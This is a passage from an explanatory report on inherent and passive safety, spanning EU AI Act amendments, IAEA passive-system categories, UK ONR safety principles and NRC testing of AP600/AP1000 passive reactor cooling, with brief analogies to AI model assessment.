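A newer part of the Act comes closer to giving providers credit for a system that lacks a dangerous ability. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The provider of a system not intended for this breaks the ban only if the system lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification". A system that could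 not produce it without major changes would therefore comply even without an output filter. But the recitals list data cleaning alongside refusal training and output filters without ranking them.

### Dates and exclusions

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also postponed Article 9, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or part of one.

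Even then, many systems will fall outside it. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and only if the product also needs an independent assessment. The Omnibus excludes AI that only improves convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can also keep selling the same model afterwards if it doesn't significantly change the design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

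Under the Omnibus, Article 9 also no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements would then cover a machine-learning person detector on the robot arm, and its manufacturer would still have to follow the stricter order of priority for the whole machine.

Article 9 does not apply to general-purpose models themselves. Their developers have separate duties and a voluntary Code of Practice. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, the article covers that system. A developer that releases a general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon has no duty under Article 9 to try to remove that ability first.

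## What do "inherent" and "passive" safety mean for a reactor?

Under machinery law, a weaker motor counts as inherently safe design even though the arm still moves. Nuclear engineers define "inherent" more strictly, and have also defined in detail what makes a system "passive".

By the late 1980s, reactor designers were using "inherent" and "passive" widely, usually without defining them and sometimes inconsistently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked a group of experts to agree on definitions, which it published in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The experts wanted definitions that matched everyday usage and that anyone who understood a system could apply without a computer model. Under their "sanity test", a definition was too loose if someone could have used it to call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe before the accidents there.

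### A hazard that cannot come back

The IAEA defines an inherent safety characteristic as safety achieved by eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of material and design concept. It gives the example of a plant that contains nothing combustible, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else happens during an accident. The IAEA treats this as absolute safety, meaning the characteristic cannot fail.

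No practical power reactor seems able to meet this standard for every hazard. Reactor fuel builds up radioactive fission products, which keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. This decay heat can melt the fuel if nothing removes it. A reactor may also have more capacity to sustain the chain reaction than steady operation needs. This excess reactivity could cause a surge in power. High temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions are further hazards. The IAEA therefore advises against calling a whole plant or reactor "inherently safe" without naming the hazard the designer has eliminated.

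The experts strongly recommended Kletz's 1985 book on cheaper and safer plants and described their approach as a concise application of his ideas, although he had never explicitly defined inherent safety. They added that the idea was not new to nuclear engineering. A 1961 safety evaluation of the *Savannah*, a nuclear-powered merchant ship, had described the inherent safety features of a pressurised water reactor in much the same way.

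The IAEA's definition is stricter than Hendershot's and would exclude the switch to diluted ammonia. According to the IAEA, no change of any kind could make a plant that meets this definition unsafe in the respect claimed. But this "absolute" guarantee seems to cover only the plant as designed. A contractor could carry cans of solvent into a plant built with nothing combustible in it, so someone still has to keep the solvent out. The same limit would matter for an AI model, because fine-tuning deliberately changes the model that an assessor examined.

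### What makes a system passive

When a hazard remains, designers add safety systems to control it. An active system relies on external power, signals or forces. A passive system relies on natural laws, the properties of materials and energy stored inside it, so it will keep working if the power fails or the operators do nothing. But its parts can still break, and people can sabotage it.

The experts first considered defining "passive" as having no moving parts, but that would have required a list of exceptions, such as rupture discs, which burst at a set pressure. They found it harder to agree on check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction and open under the fluid's own pressure. Some doubted that these valves were reliable enough to call passive. The group eventually decided that the definition should depend on how a device works and not on how reliable it is, since the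 reliability of passive and active devices alike depends on how well they are engineered.

A safety system that has to change from its normal state to its protective state needs three things:

1. Something must start it, such as a signal or a change in pressure.
2. Something must drive the change, such as gravity or electric power.
3. It must have the means to keep operating afterwards.

The IAEA calls a system passive if it provides all three for itself. Many real systems nearly meet this definition, so the IAEA divided passive systems into four categories.

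| Category | What moves | External signal to start? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | No | The metal cladding that seals in nuclear fuel |
| B | Fluid only | No | Air that rises past a hot containment building and cools it |
| C | Mechanical parts, with or without fluid | No | A spring-loaded relief valve that opens under excess pressure |
| D | Mechanical parts and often fluid, after a signal | Yes | Control rods that fall into the reactor when an automatic system releases them |

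Category D is a compromise, which the IAEA describes as "passive execution/active initiation". An external signal may start the system, but it must then run by passive processes. The IAEA restricts how the system may start in order to keep the main benefits of a passive system. The energy must be stored, for example in a battery, compressed gas or raised water, not drawn from the mains or a running generator. The only active components allowed are controls, instruments and valves, and a valve that starts the system may act only once, using stored energy.

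These restrictions allow a battery-powered valve but not a button that an operator has to press. The battery works during a power cut, so the system doesn't depend on an outside supply. A button would make the system depend on somebody noticing the accident and responding correctly, which passive safety is meant to avoid.

### Classifying an emergency cooling system

Many existing reactors have accumulators, which are tanks that inject water if the reactor loses its coolant. The IAEA's *Passive Safety Systems and Natural Circulation in Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2009) describes a typical one. Cold water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, fills about three-quarters of the tank, and pressurised nitrogen or another inert gas fills the rest. A pipe with check valves connects the tank to the reactor.

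An accumulator is a tank of water and compressed gas, connected to the reactor through check valves. During normal operation, the reactor's pressure is higher than the tank's and holds the valves shut. If a pipe breaks and the reactor's pressure drops below the gas pressure, the valves open and the gas pushes the water into the reactor until the water runs out or the pressures equalise. The accumulator is passive because the fall in pressure starts it and the compressed gas keeps it going, without an outside signal or power supply.

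Water moves in the accumulator, so it cannot be in Category A. Its check valves also move, which rules out Category B. No external signal opens the valves, so the accumulator belongs in Category C.

Some newer designs also use a core make-up tank, which sits above the reactor at the same pressure, so cold water flows down from it as soon as a valve at the bottom opens. The IAEA puts this tank in Category D because the valve needs a signal to open. The accumulator would move to Category D too if a designer added a valve that stayed closed until a signal opened it, even though compressed gas would still drive the water.

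The category also depends on which parts the assessor includes. The accumulator's steel tank is Category A on its own because it has no moving parts. A vendor could describe the tank accurately and still give a customer too high an opinion of the whole system, which cannot work if the check valves stick.

### Passive does not mean reliable

The IAEA warned in 1991 that being passive does not guarantee that a safety feature is reliable, let alone adequate. A feature in a lower category is also not necessarily less desirable than one in a higher category. Operators can adjust active systems more precisely, which may help them manage an accident. The categories therefore describe how a system works and are not an order of preference like the one Britain's nuclear regulator uses.

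The 2009 document is equally cautious and states that it does not recommend passive systems over active ones. Passive systems can save the cost of installing and maintaining several pumps with independent power supplies, so a designer may have good reasons to choose a passive system even if it is no safer.

The IAEA's 2023 *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* still treats the 1991 document as the most common reference for classifying passive systems. It repeats the advice against calling a whole plant "inherently safe". It also discourages "walk away safe", because the phrase could suggest that operators would leave during an accident. In 1991 the IAEA recommended instead stating a grace period, the time the plant stays safe without anyone acting.

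The two documents treat manual initiation differently, however. The 2023 definition of a passive system includes one that is "automatically or manually initiated". A cooling system that an operator starts by pressing a button could therefore be passive under that definition, although the 1991 criteria would exclude it from Category D. Two vendors could both truthfully advertise passive cooling even if only one of their plants could start it without an operator. An assessor should ask what starts a system before giving it credit for being passive.

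### When every part works and the system still fails

An active system usually fails because a component fails, such as a pump that does not start. A passive system can fail with every component intact, because the natural process that drives it is too weak for the conditions. Engineers call this functional failure, which Pagani, Apostolakis and Hejzlar (2005) define in *The Impact of Uncertainties on the Performance of Passive Systems* as the possibility that the load on a system exceeds its capacity.

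For example, many passive systems use natural circulation to carry away decay heat. Water heated by the reactor becomes less dense and rises to a cooler place, where it gives up its heat, becomes denser and sinks back. The Engineering Library's *Natural Circulation* explains that the difference in density drives the flow, which continues only while heat enters at the bottom and leaves at the top.

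The force available is small. Suppose that the rising and falling columns of water are both 10 metres high, and that the cold water is 50 kg per cubic metre denser than the hot water. The driving pressure is the density difference multiplied by the strength of gravity and the height:

50 × 9.81 × 10 = 4,905 pascals, or about 4.9 kPa

This is roughly the pressure at the bottom of half a metre of water. A pump that can lift water 50 metres produces about 490 kPa, a hundred times as much.

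Now suppose that friction in the pipes uses up 4.5 kPa at the flow needed to cool the reactor, which leaves the loop a little to spare. Then deposits build up inside the pipes and add 1 kPa of friction. The same flow would now take 5.5 kPa, more than the loop has, so the water slows down. Slower water picks up more heat on each pass, which increases the density difference and restores some of the flow. If it doesn't restore enough, the reactor overheats even though nothing has broken. The same deposits would make little difference to the pump.

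The IAEA's *Natural circulation in water cooled nuclear power plants* (2005) calls for careful design and analysis because these forces are weak. *Passive Safety System Reliability*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation for the electricity industry, also warns about ageing, because corrosion and dirty heat exchangers can affect passive systems much more than active ones. Passive systems tend to deteriorate gradually, so their owners need to monitor them even when nothing appears to be wrong.

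### Estimating the chance of functional failure

Engineers can use the records of many similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail to start. They have no comparable records for natural circulation in a new reactor, so they usually rely on computer simulations. The most established approach, called Reliability Methods for Passive Systems, begins with a particular accident and a definition of failure, such as the fuel cladding exceeding a certain temperature. Engineers then model the flow of water and heat, and assign a range of likely values to each input they are unsure about, such as the starting conditions. They often choose these ranges by expert judgement. They run the model many times with different combinations of inputs to estimate how often the system would fail.

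Galushin, Trundle and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, in *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems*. The reactor's isolation condenser system has three cooling loops, any one of which should be enough. Steam from the reactor rises into heat exchangers submerged in a pool of water, where it condenses, and the water drains back by gravity. Each loop starts when either of its two valves opens.

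Galushin and colleagues ran 93 simulations of one loop after a reactor shutdown. The peak cladding temperature averaged about 296°C and hardly varied, while the limit was 1,204°C. No run came close to failing, and the calculated probability of failure was effectively zero. They considered zero inappropriate because natural circulation is complicated and they had varied few inputs. Instead, they used a probability of 1 in 10 million, a judgement they supported by comparing it with the rarest component failure in their wider risk model and with another study's estimate for a different reactor.

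The simulations alone could not justify such a small number, because a system that failed 3 percent of the time would still get through 93 runs without a failure about one time in 17. The gap of about 900 degrees between the hottest cladding and the limit is stronger evidence, but it is convincing only if the model includes everything that could stop the circulation. Galushin and colleagues left out gases that do not condense, which can collect in a heat exchanger and reduce the heat it removes.

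They then combined this estimate with the chance of ordinary equipment failures and found that the whole system had about a 1 in 4 million chance of being unavailable when needed. Faulty signals that closed valves accounted for more than 80 percent of that chance, most often while the third loop was out for maintenance, and a shared fault in the heat exchangers for another 16 percent. Failure of natural circulation contributed almost nothing, and making it a hundred times more likely raised the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core by only 0.6 percent.

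That result is reassuring, but it depends on assuming that circulation fails independently in each loop. Gas from the reactor could plausibly reach all three loops at once. If a shared cause had a 1 in 10 million chance of stopping circulation in every loop, the chance of losing the whole system would rise by about 40 percent. If the shared cause were a hundred times more likely, the chance of losing the system would be about 40 times the original estimate.

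Pagani and colleagues studied passive cooling for a gas-cooled fast reactor and found that functional failures contributed substantially to the system's chance of failing. An active system could be more reliable for that reactor. ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, concluded more generally that passive systems are about as safe as active ones, or less safe.

Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues (2026) report in *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis* that different treatments of uncertainty can change the estimated reliability of a passive system by orders of magnitude, and that regulators have typically accepted these estimates only as supplementary evidence. When nobody can quantify an uncertainty well, regulators want cautious assumptions. They pay less attention to the exact probability of failure than to whether the system has enough margin. Physical tests, such as those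 for the AP600, an American passively cooled design, can help to establish that margin.

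## How does the UK nuclear regulator rank safety measures?

Unlike the IAEA, Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) states an order of preference for safety measures in its Safety Assessment Principles. ONR wrote the principles for its own inspectors, who use them to judge the safety cases that operators and reactor designers submit. Designers may consult them too, but ONR warns that they are not sufficient as a design standard.

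### Guidance with a legal duty behind it

Most of the principles are not law. They use the word "should", and inspectors give more weight to the overall balance of safety than to whether a plant satisfies every principle. An operator may take a different approach if it can show an equivalent outcome, though inspectors may then look at its case in more depth.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". An operator normally starts by showing that it follows established good practice. If no established practice fits, it must keep adding measures until it can show that the cost of any more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk. A measure may therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than its safety benefit is worth. The same test applies to safer designs, so an operator can keep a hazardous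 process if the cost of replacing it would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

### The 2014 edition

The current edition dates from November 2014, with minor corrections in January 2020. It followed a review of the lessons from the Fukushima accident, although Britain's chief nuclear inspector had found no significant gaps in the previous edition.

Under the first key engineering principle, EKP.1, designers should aim to make every nuclear facility inherently safe, "consistent with the operational purposes of the facility". They can move towards this by holding smaller amounts of harmful material, controlling its physical state and limiting the energy in the process. The first two resemble the chemical engineers' strategies of minimising and moderating. But ONR is much stricter about calling a design inherently safe, because the designer must demonstrate that the harm is physically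 impossible.

ONR gives the example of a criticality-safe vessel. When a uranium or plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split more atoms or escape through the surface of the material. If too few escape, a chain reaction sustains itself, and the radiation can kill people nearby. A designer can prevent this by making the vessel so narrow that enough neutrons always escape.

Suppose a plant has to store 100 litres of plutonium solution. In a drum 50 cm across, the liquid would be about 51 cm deep, with a surface area of about 1.2 square metres. In a column 15 cm across, it would be about 5.7 metres deep, with a surface area of about 2.7 square metres. Whether 15 cm is narrow enough depends on the solution and what surrounds the column, because nearby water can reflect neutrons back into it. If the designer has allowed for the worst of these conditions, no alarm or valve has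 to work to prevent a chain reaction.

The narrow column rules out only that harm. The solution is still radioactive, and a leak would contaminate the building. Draining the column into the drum would also remove the protection, which comes from the vessel's shape, not the liquid.

Where inherent safety isn't achievable, ONR wants a facility to tolerate faults. Under EKP.2, a failure should move the plant towards a safer state or make no significant difference. If it makes things worse, it should do so slowly. For example, suppose the spent fuel in a pond gives off 1 megawatt of heat and the cooling pump stops. Ignoring heat lost to the surroundings, 1,000 tonnes of water would take about 70 hours to warm by 60°C, while 100 tonnes would take only 7 hours. Neither pond is inherently safe, but the larger one gives operators much more time to repair the pump.

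For the safety measures that a facility still needs, ONR gives an order of preference under EKP.5:

1. Passive measures, which do not rely on control systems, active safety systems or people.
2. Active engineered measures that start automatically.
3. Active engineered measures that somebody has to start after a fault.
4. Administrative measures.
5. Mitigation, such as filtering or scrubbing a release.

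This list omits inherent safety, presumably because an eliminated hazard needs no safety measure. It also separates automatic from manual systems, which both count as engineering controls in CDC's hierarchy. Mitigation fits awkwardly at the end because it is the only step defined by when a measure acts rather than how it works. A filter with no moving parts could therefore belong at both the top and the bottom of the list.

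### The 2026 draft

ONR (2025) announced a review of the principles and planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026. In July 2026, it opened a consultation on a draft instead. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) sets a target of December 2026 for the final version.

KP.5 in the draft keeps inherent safety as the aim, and KP.6 repeats the principle on fault tolerance almost word for word. However, KP.5 no longer mentions the criticality-safe vessel, and the draft lacks the 2014 edition's glossary, which requires designers to demonstrate physical impossibility. The omission may be a side effect of shortening the document. An inherently safe design must still ensure that the harm "cannot happen", but the older wording made it clearer what a designer had to prove.

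KP.7 replaces the five-step list with four steps and leaves out mitigation. ONR explains that measures at every stage of protection may be passive, active or manual "to varying extents", so a filter's rank would presumably now depend on how it works.

ONR also now treats passive safety as a matter of degree. Its draft lists several aspects of passivity, such as needing no signal and no external power. The table applies them to a radiation shield, which is ONR's example of a fully passive measure, and to three kinds of cooling equipment.

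| Aspect | Fixed radiation shield | Accumulator with check valves | Core make-up tank | Mains-powered pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no signal to start | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Has no moving mechanical parts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Has no working fluid | Yes | No | No | No |
| Needs no external power | Yes | Yes | Yes, if stored energy opens the valve | No |

ONR prefers measures with many passive aspects because it expects them to be more reliable "in general". The IAEA warned that a passive feature is not necessarily reliable. The two positions are compatible if ONR's preference is only a starting assumption. Early in a project, designers may have no failure records for the systems they are comparing, so it makes sense to favour the one with fewer signals, power supplies and moving parts that could fail.

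But counting these aspects would not reveal a functional failure. A natural circulation loop with no valves would have every aspect in the table except the absence of a working fluid, and its flow could still be too weak.

### Why one good measure is not enough

In both editions, ONR adds a note that choosing a measure near the top of the list does not rule out lower ones. The reason is defence in depth, which means providing several independent barriers so that another can take over if one fails. ONR describes five levels, based on IAEA requirements:

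| Level | Aim | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, sound construction and maintenance |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control systems, alarms and operating procedures |
| 3 | Stop a fault from becoming an accident | Safety systems and multiple barriers |
| 4 | Control a severe accident and limit its effects | Extra equipment and accident management |
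| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release | Emergency response on and off the site |

ONR wants effective barriers early in this sequence, so that the later ones are rarely needed. In the 2014 edition, it rejects mitigation at Level 4 as a substitute for preventing or controlling faults.

Extra barriers help much less if the same event can defeat them all. Suppose a plant has three barriers and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. Now suppose a flood disables all three once in every 1,000 times they are needed. The chance of losing them all is then about 1 in 1,000, and replacing one with a better barrier will hardly help if the flood can disable that one too.

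### What a smaller hazard earns

ONR asks less of an operator that reduces a hazard. It expects fewer barriers and a more limited analysis at a low-hazard facility. If the operator can show that any radiation doses would be low enough, it may not need to study the effects beyond the site in detail.

Inspectors also give less attention to lower risks. Under the 2026 draft, they should not seek further improvements once a credible estimate puts an individual's risk of dying from a radiation accident below 1 in a million a year. The operator's legal duty to reduce risk still applies below that level. ONR would consider a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) says it will update this framework after a government panel reports on which nuclear risks are tolerable.

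A low estimate of risk carries less weight when the hazard is large or poorly understood. Inspectors may then concentrate on the hazard, and KP.1 calls for a more rigorous and comprehensive demonstration of safety. Under the 2014 edition, operators who are unsure whether they have a radiological hazard, and cannot show that it is absent, should also assume a hazard of an appropriate size and justify their choice.

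Under a similar rule for AI, an assessor would assume that a model had a dangerous ability until the developer showed that it did not.

### Practical elimination

ONR expects operators to demonstrate that they have "practically eliminated" the sequences of events that could release a lot of radioactive material, or release it before people can be protected. They can do this by showing that a sequence is physically impossible, or that safety measures make it extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence".

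"Practically eliminated" therefore includes accidents that could still happen. A building that contains no nuclear fuel cannot have a fuel meltdown, so nobody needs to estimate how often its cooling will fail. An operator that keeps fuel there has to show that its protection is good enough.

Under the 2026 draft, operators should show that any sequence that remains possible has an extremely low frequency and that suitable safety measures are in place across the first four levels of defence in depth. They should use both probabilistic methods, which estimate how often failures will occur, and deterministic methods, which test the design against fixed rules and usually cautious assumptions. ONR accepts that demonstrating safety both ways may be disproportionate for some facilities.

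In the 2014 edition, ONR states that an operator cannot claim practical elimination simply because a very small calculated probability meets a target. Inspectors should assess each claim separately and allow for gaps in scientific knowledge, such as how a molten reactor core behaves. The BWRX-300 simulations illustrate the problem because they left out gases that could impede the flow.

These rules mainly address faults and accidents. Under the 2014 edition, inspectors do not normally consider theft or sabotage when they decide which preventive measures an operator needs for safety, although they do consider how to limit the consequences. ONR has separate principles for security. It would be hard to separate safety from security in this way for an AI model built without a dangerous ability, because the safety claim itself has to cover deliberate attempts to restore that ability.

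### Questioning a passive claim

Westinghouse, an American reactor company, identified passive core cooling as the key safety innovation in its AP1000 reactor. ONR examined the AP1000 under its Generic Design Assessment, which reviews a reactor design before anyone builds it in Britain. According to ONR, the design received interim acceptance in 2011 with 51 issues that Westinghouse had to resolve before any construction that affected nuclear safety could begin. Westinghouse paused the process and returned in 2014 to work on the issues.

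One issue concerned a heat exchanger that uses natural circulation to carry decay heat from the reactor to a large tank of water inside the containment building. It needs no pump, but it can cool the reactor only if the water absorbs heat as well as the designers expect. ONR wanted Westinghouse to validate the tank's cooling function, even though the system used the kind of protection that ONR prefers under its principles.

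During the earlier stage of the review, an inspector also chose some of the equipment that starts passive cooling for what ONR calls a "deep slice" assessment. This equipment was the cooling system's squib valves, which are opened by an explosive charge. Gravity can supply cooling water without a pump, but the water can't flow through a valve that fails to open.

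## What tests came before passive reactor cooling was credited?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the AP1000 design in September 2004, seven years before ONR gave it interim acceptance. By 2004 Westinghouse had been testing passive cooling for well over a decade, first for a smaller reactor, the AP600, and the NRC had run its own experiments. US rules required much of this testing, because the NRC may not approve a passive reactor until the designer has demonstrated that its safety features work.

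### Three demands and an alternative

The rule is now section 50.43(e) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* gives the text as it stood in June 2026. It applies to designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors NRC licensed before 1997, and to any design that uses "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to perform its safety functions. The designer has to meet three demands:

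1. It must demonstrate the performance of each safety feature.
2. It must show that the effects the features have on one another are acceptable.
3. It must have enough data to check the computer models used in the safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and accidents.

For the first two, the designer may use analysis, tests, experience or a combination. Analysis alone can't satisfy the third, because the data are needed to check whether the analysis is trustworthy. A company may therefore calculate how its reactor would behave in an accident that nobody has staged, but only with a computer program that has been compared with experiments under similar conditions.

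The rule covers "inherent" means as well as passive ones. A designer who claims to have eliminated a hazard still has to demonstrate it.

The alternative is to build a prototype plant and test it over the same range of conditions, including specified accidents. The NRC may then impose extra requirements on the prototype's location, safety features and operation. This makes sense because people nearby would otherwise depend on the features still being tested.

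The earlier version of the rule, section 52.47(b)(2), dates from 1989 and applied to both Westinghouse designs. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B—Standard Design Certifications*, contained the same three requirements but also specified that the prototype had to be "full-size" and "appropriately sited". The NRC has put a similar requirement in Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules. eCFR's *Design requirements* states that the demonstration must account for the conditions in which a feature has to work throughout the plant's lifetime. That seems a useful addition, given EPRI's warning about ageing.

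### How the AP600 cools itself after a pipe break

Westinghouse chose to meet the three demands instead of building a prototype, so it had to show that a series of passive systems would work in the right order after a pipe broke. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2004) describes the sequence. The figures below are for the AP1000, which has the same arrangement of systems as the AP600.

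1. Water escapes through the break. The pressure or water level falls in the pressuriser, a vessel connected to the reactor, and this triggers a signal. The signal opens valves on two core make-up tanks and on a heat exchanger that sits inside a much larger tank of water.
2. Cold water flows down from the make-up tanks into the reactor while hot water from the reactor rises to replace it. Reactor water also circulates through the heat exchanger and gives up heat to the large tank. Once steam reaches the pipes that feed the make-up tanks, the hot water stops rising and the tanks start to drain.
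3. When either make-up tank is down to 67.5 percent of its volume, valves start to open in stages and let steam out of the reactor. The first three stages release it under water in the large tank. A fourth opens at 20 percent and releases steam straight into the containment building.
4. When the reactor's pressure falls below about 4.8 megapascals, compressed nitrogen pushes water in from the accumulators.
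5. When the pressure in the reactor is within about 0.1 megapascals of the pressure in the building, the large tank can drain into the reactor by gravity.
6. Steam condenses on the inside of the building's steel shell, and the water runs back to the large tank or to a sump, from which it can return to the reactor. Air and a film of evaporating water cool the shell from outside.

The valves open more holes in a leaking reactor to lower its pressure. The large tank supplies only 0.1 megapascals, the pressure under about 10 metres of water, so it can't force water into a reactor at high pressure. If the valves did not lower the pressure, most of the plant's emergency water would not reach the reactor.

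A conventional plant would use pumps for much of this, and engineers had plenty of experience with pumps. The industry had very little experience with passive safety systems like the AP600's, apart from accumulators. Passive systems may be simpler than active ones, but the NRC thought they might be more vulnerable to interactions, because small pressure differences drive the water and one system can easily disrupt another.

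If a computer program overestimates how quickly the make-up tanks drain, it will also predict that the steam valves open, the pressure falls and the gravity flow starts earlier than they would in a real plant. The predicted accident could therefore be badly wrong even if each part of the program were nearly right. Operators might also complicate the accident by starting the plant's ordinary pumps to help.

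Existing programs had not been checked for these conditions. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, Westinghouse kept the methods it already used to analyse some accidents at conventional plants and added models of the make-up tanks and the heat exchanger. It then chose tests for new features that lacked directly applicable data.

### Tests of individual systems

Westinghouse ran some tests between 1986 and 1989, while it was still developing the concept, and many of the larger ones in 1993 and 1994. For each test of a safety system, NRC wanted a specification, complete data with error estimates, and an analysis showing that Westinghouse understood the results. For tests on scaled-down equipment, NRC also wanted a report justifying the scale.

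| System | Test equipment | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Core make-up tank | One tank, half the height and about an eighth of the diameter | Will it drain as predicted when steam condenses inside it? |
| Steam-release valves, stages 1 to 3 | Full-size pipes and outlet, with one real valve per stage | How much steam and water can pass through? |
| Residual-heat exchanger | Three full-length tubes, out of several hundred | How much heat can the tubes transfer to the tank? |
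| Containment shell | Steel vessel, one-eighth scale | How well do condensation inside and evaporation outside remove heat? |
| Water on the dome | Full-size section covering an eighth of the dome | Does the water spread over the surface? |
| Air flow around the shell | Wind-tunnel models from about 1/30 to 1/800 scale | Can wind hold back the rising air? |

The make-up tank tests took place in Pennsylvania. Engineers fed steam into cold water, let the pressure fall gradually and, in the most realistic series, circulated hot water through the tank before draining it. The NRC found that the data covered most of the conditions expected in the tank. The equipment couldn't reach the lowest pressures, but the NRC accepted the gap because larger experiments on the whole cooling system would cover those pressures.

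ENEA hosted the valve tests at Casaccia in Italy. Each of the first three stages has two valves in a row, and the engineers installed one real valve and used a narrowed piece of pipe to imitate the other. The equipment was full size, so scale was not much of an issue. Westinghouse did not test the fourth stage separately, arguing that it had sized that stage cautiously and would test it as part of the whole system.

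The heat exchanger caused more argument. Westinghouse had tested three straight, vertical tubes before NRC's staff began to review its test programme, but the real exchanger has a large bundle of C-shaped tubes. One concern was that steam might blanket the outside of the tubes and stop water from cooling them. NRC (1996) recorded a meeting about unexplained anomalies in the results and whether findings for single tubes would apply to a bundle. NRC's staff favoured some more testing, possibly at the plant itself, while Westinghouse preferred a bounding analysis, a calculation using deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

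NRC eventually accepted the straight-tube results, partly because of a blind test, in which analysts predict the outcome of an experiment before they see it. NRC had its own experiments at a facility called ROSA, whose exchanger had C-shaped tubes and about one-thirtieth as many as the real exchanger. For two of these experiments, NRC told Westinghouse how fast the water entered the exchanger, how hot it was and how warm the surrounding tank was. Westinghouse then calculated the temperatures of the tubes and the water that came out. Its answers were within a few degrees of the measurements at every time and place.

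Two experiments are a small sample, but Westinghouse had developed its formula using straight tubes and could not adjust it to fit the experimental results. The match is therefore better evidence than an equally close match to data Westinghouse already had.

A blind test of containment cooling went less smoothly. Westinghouse's analysts had to predict the pressure and temperatures inside the one-eighth-scale vessel from the test conditions, including the flow of steam into it. The steam meter was working near the bottom of its range and, judging by the water that had condensed, read 15 to 20 percent too low. The test engineers told the analysts to add 15 percent. After the analysts had made their prediction, the condensation data showed that the average flow they had used was still too low, so Westinghouse corrected it and repeated the calculation.

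NRC accepted the test. The analysts had corrected a faulty input, which is different from adjusting a model until it gives the right answer. But they had seen data from the experiment before they produced the final comparison, so that comparison was weaker evidence than the ROSA check.

The containment tests also showed that evaporation removed about 75 percent of the heat from the outside of the vessel, and warming the cold water film removed another 17 percent. Air and radiation carried away the rest directly. Cooling therefore depended heavily on where the water went. For the same wetted area, stripes of water around the vessel cooled it better than a film that covered one side and left the rest dry.

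NRC staff watched some of the tests and found fault with some of the measurements. On the full-size section of dome, the water film was wavy and uneven, and they thought Westinghouse had taken too few thickness readings to describe the flow accurately. The one-eighth-scale vessel had no sampling lines in its dead-end compartments, where the staff expected the most noncondensable gas.

### Tests of the whole cooling system

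The second demand concerns how the features affect one another, which tests of individual parts could not show. Westinghouse therefore used two models of the entire cooling system, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

SPES-2, in Piacenza, Italy, was as tall as the real plant and could run at its full pressure and temperature, but had only about 1/395 of its volume. Westinghouse used it to study the first part of an accident, from the break until the large tank began to supply a steady flow. The 1994 tests covered leaks from the equivalent of a 25-millimetre hole to a complete break in an emergency injection pipe, all of which engineers class as small breaks. They also covered a burst steam-generator tube and a break in the main steam pipe.

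APEX, at Oregon State University, was a quarter of the plant's height and had 1/192 of its volume. It ran at low pressure, which suited tests of the later part of an accident, when gravity has to supply the water for a long time. Westinghouse simulated breaks at several places in the system, equivalent to holes about 13 to 203 millimetres across. It continued each test after the pressure had fallen to see whether the source of cooling water would switch from the large tank to the sump. The NRC also ran tests at APEX. According to its *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification*, the NRC used about 75 tests from the facility when it reviewed the AP600.

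One surprise at APEX involved water hammer, which can happen when cold water meets steam in a confined space. The steam collapses suddenly, and water rushes in and slams into whatever is in its way. NRC had been concerned about this in the pipes that inject emergency water. The tests showed no sign of a significant event there, but they did show some evidence of water hammer inside the reactor vessel when the accumulators were injecting quickly. Westinghouse estimated that the peak pressure in a real AP600 would be below 1.03 megapascals, and it had designed the affected parts to withstand a pressure difference of 2.76 megapascals.

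### How a small model can represent a large plant

A quarter-height model is useful only if its water behaves like the water in the plant. Engineers check this by comparing ratios, such as the ratio of the force driving the flow to the friction resisting it. If the important ratios match, the flow should follow the same course, though perhaps faster or slower.

In the natural circulation loop described earlier, for example, two columns of water 10 metres high produced a driving pressure of 4,905 pascals. Friction used up 4,500 pascals, leaving about 8 percent.

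In a loop a quarter as high, with the same difference in density, the driving pressure also falls to a quarter:

50 × 9.81 × 2.5 = 1,226 pascals

Water that falls a quarter of the distance reaches half the speed, because speed grows with the square root of height. Friction in fast, turbulent flow grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it falls to a quarter, or 1,125 pascals, and the small loop also has about 8 percent left over. If its pipes were too rough or too narrow, friction would use up a larger share, and the small loop would make the real plant look worse than it was. Pipes that were too smooth would be more dangerous, because the test would then overstate how well the real plant worked.

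Time changes as well. The water has a quarter of the distance to cover at half the speed, so it takes half as long:

¼ ÷ ½ = ½

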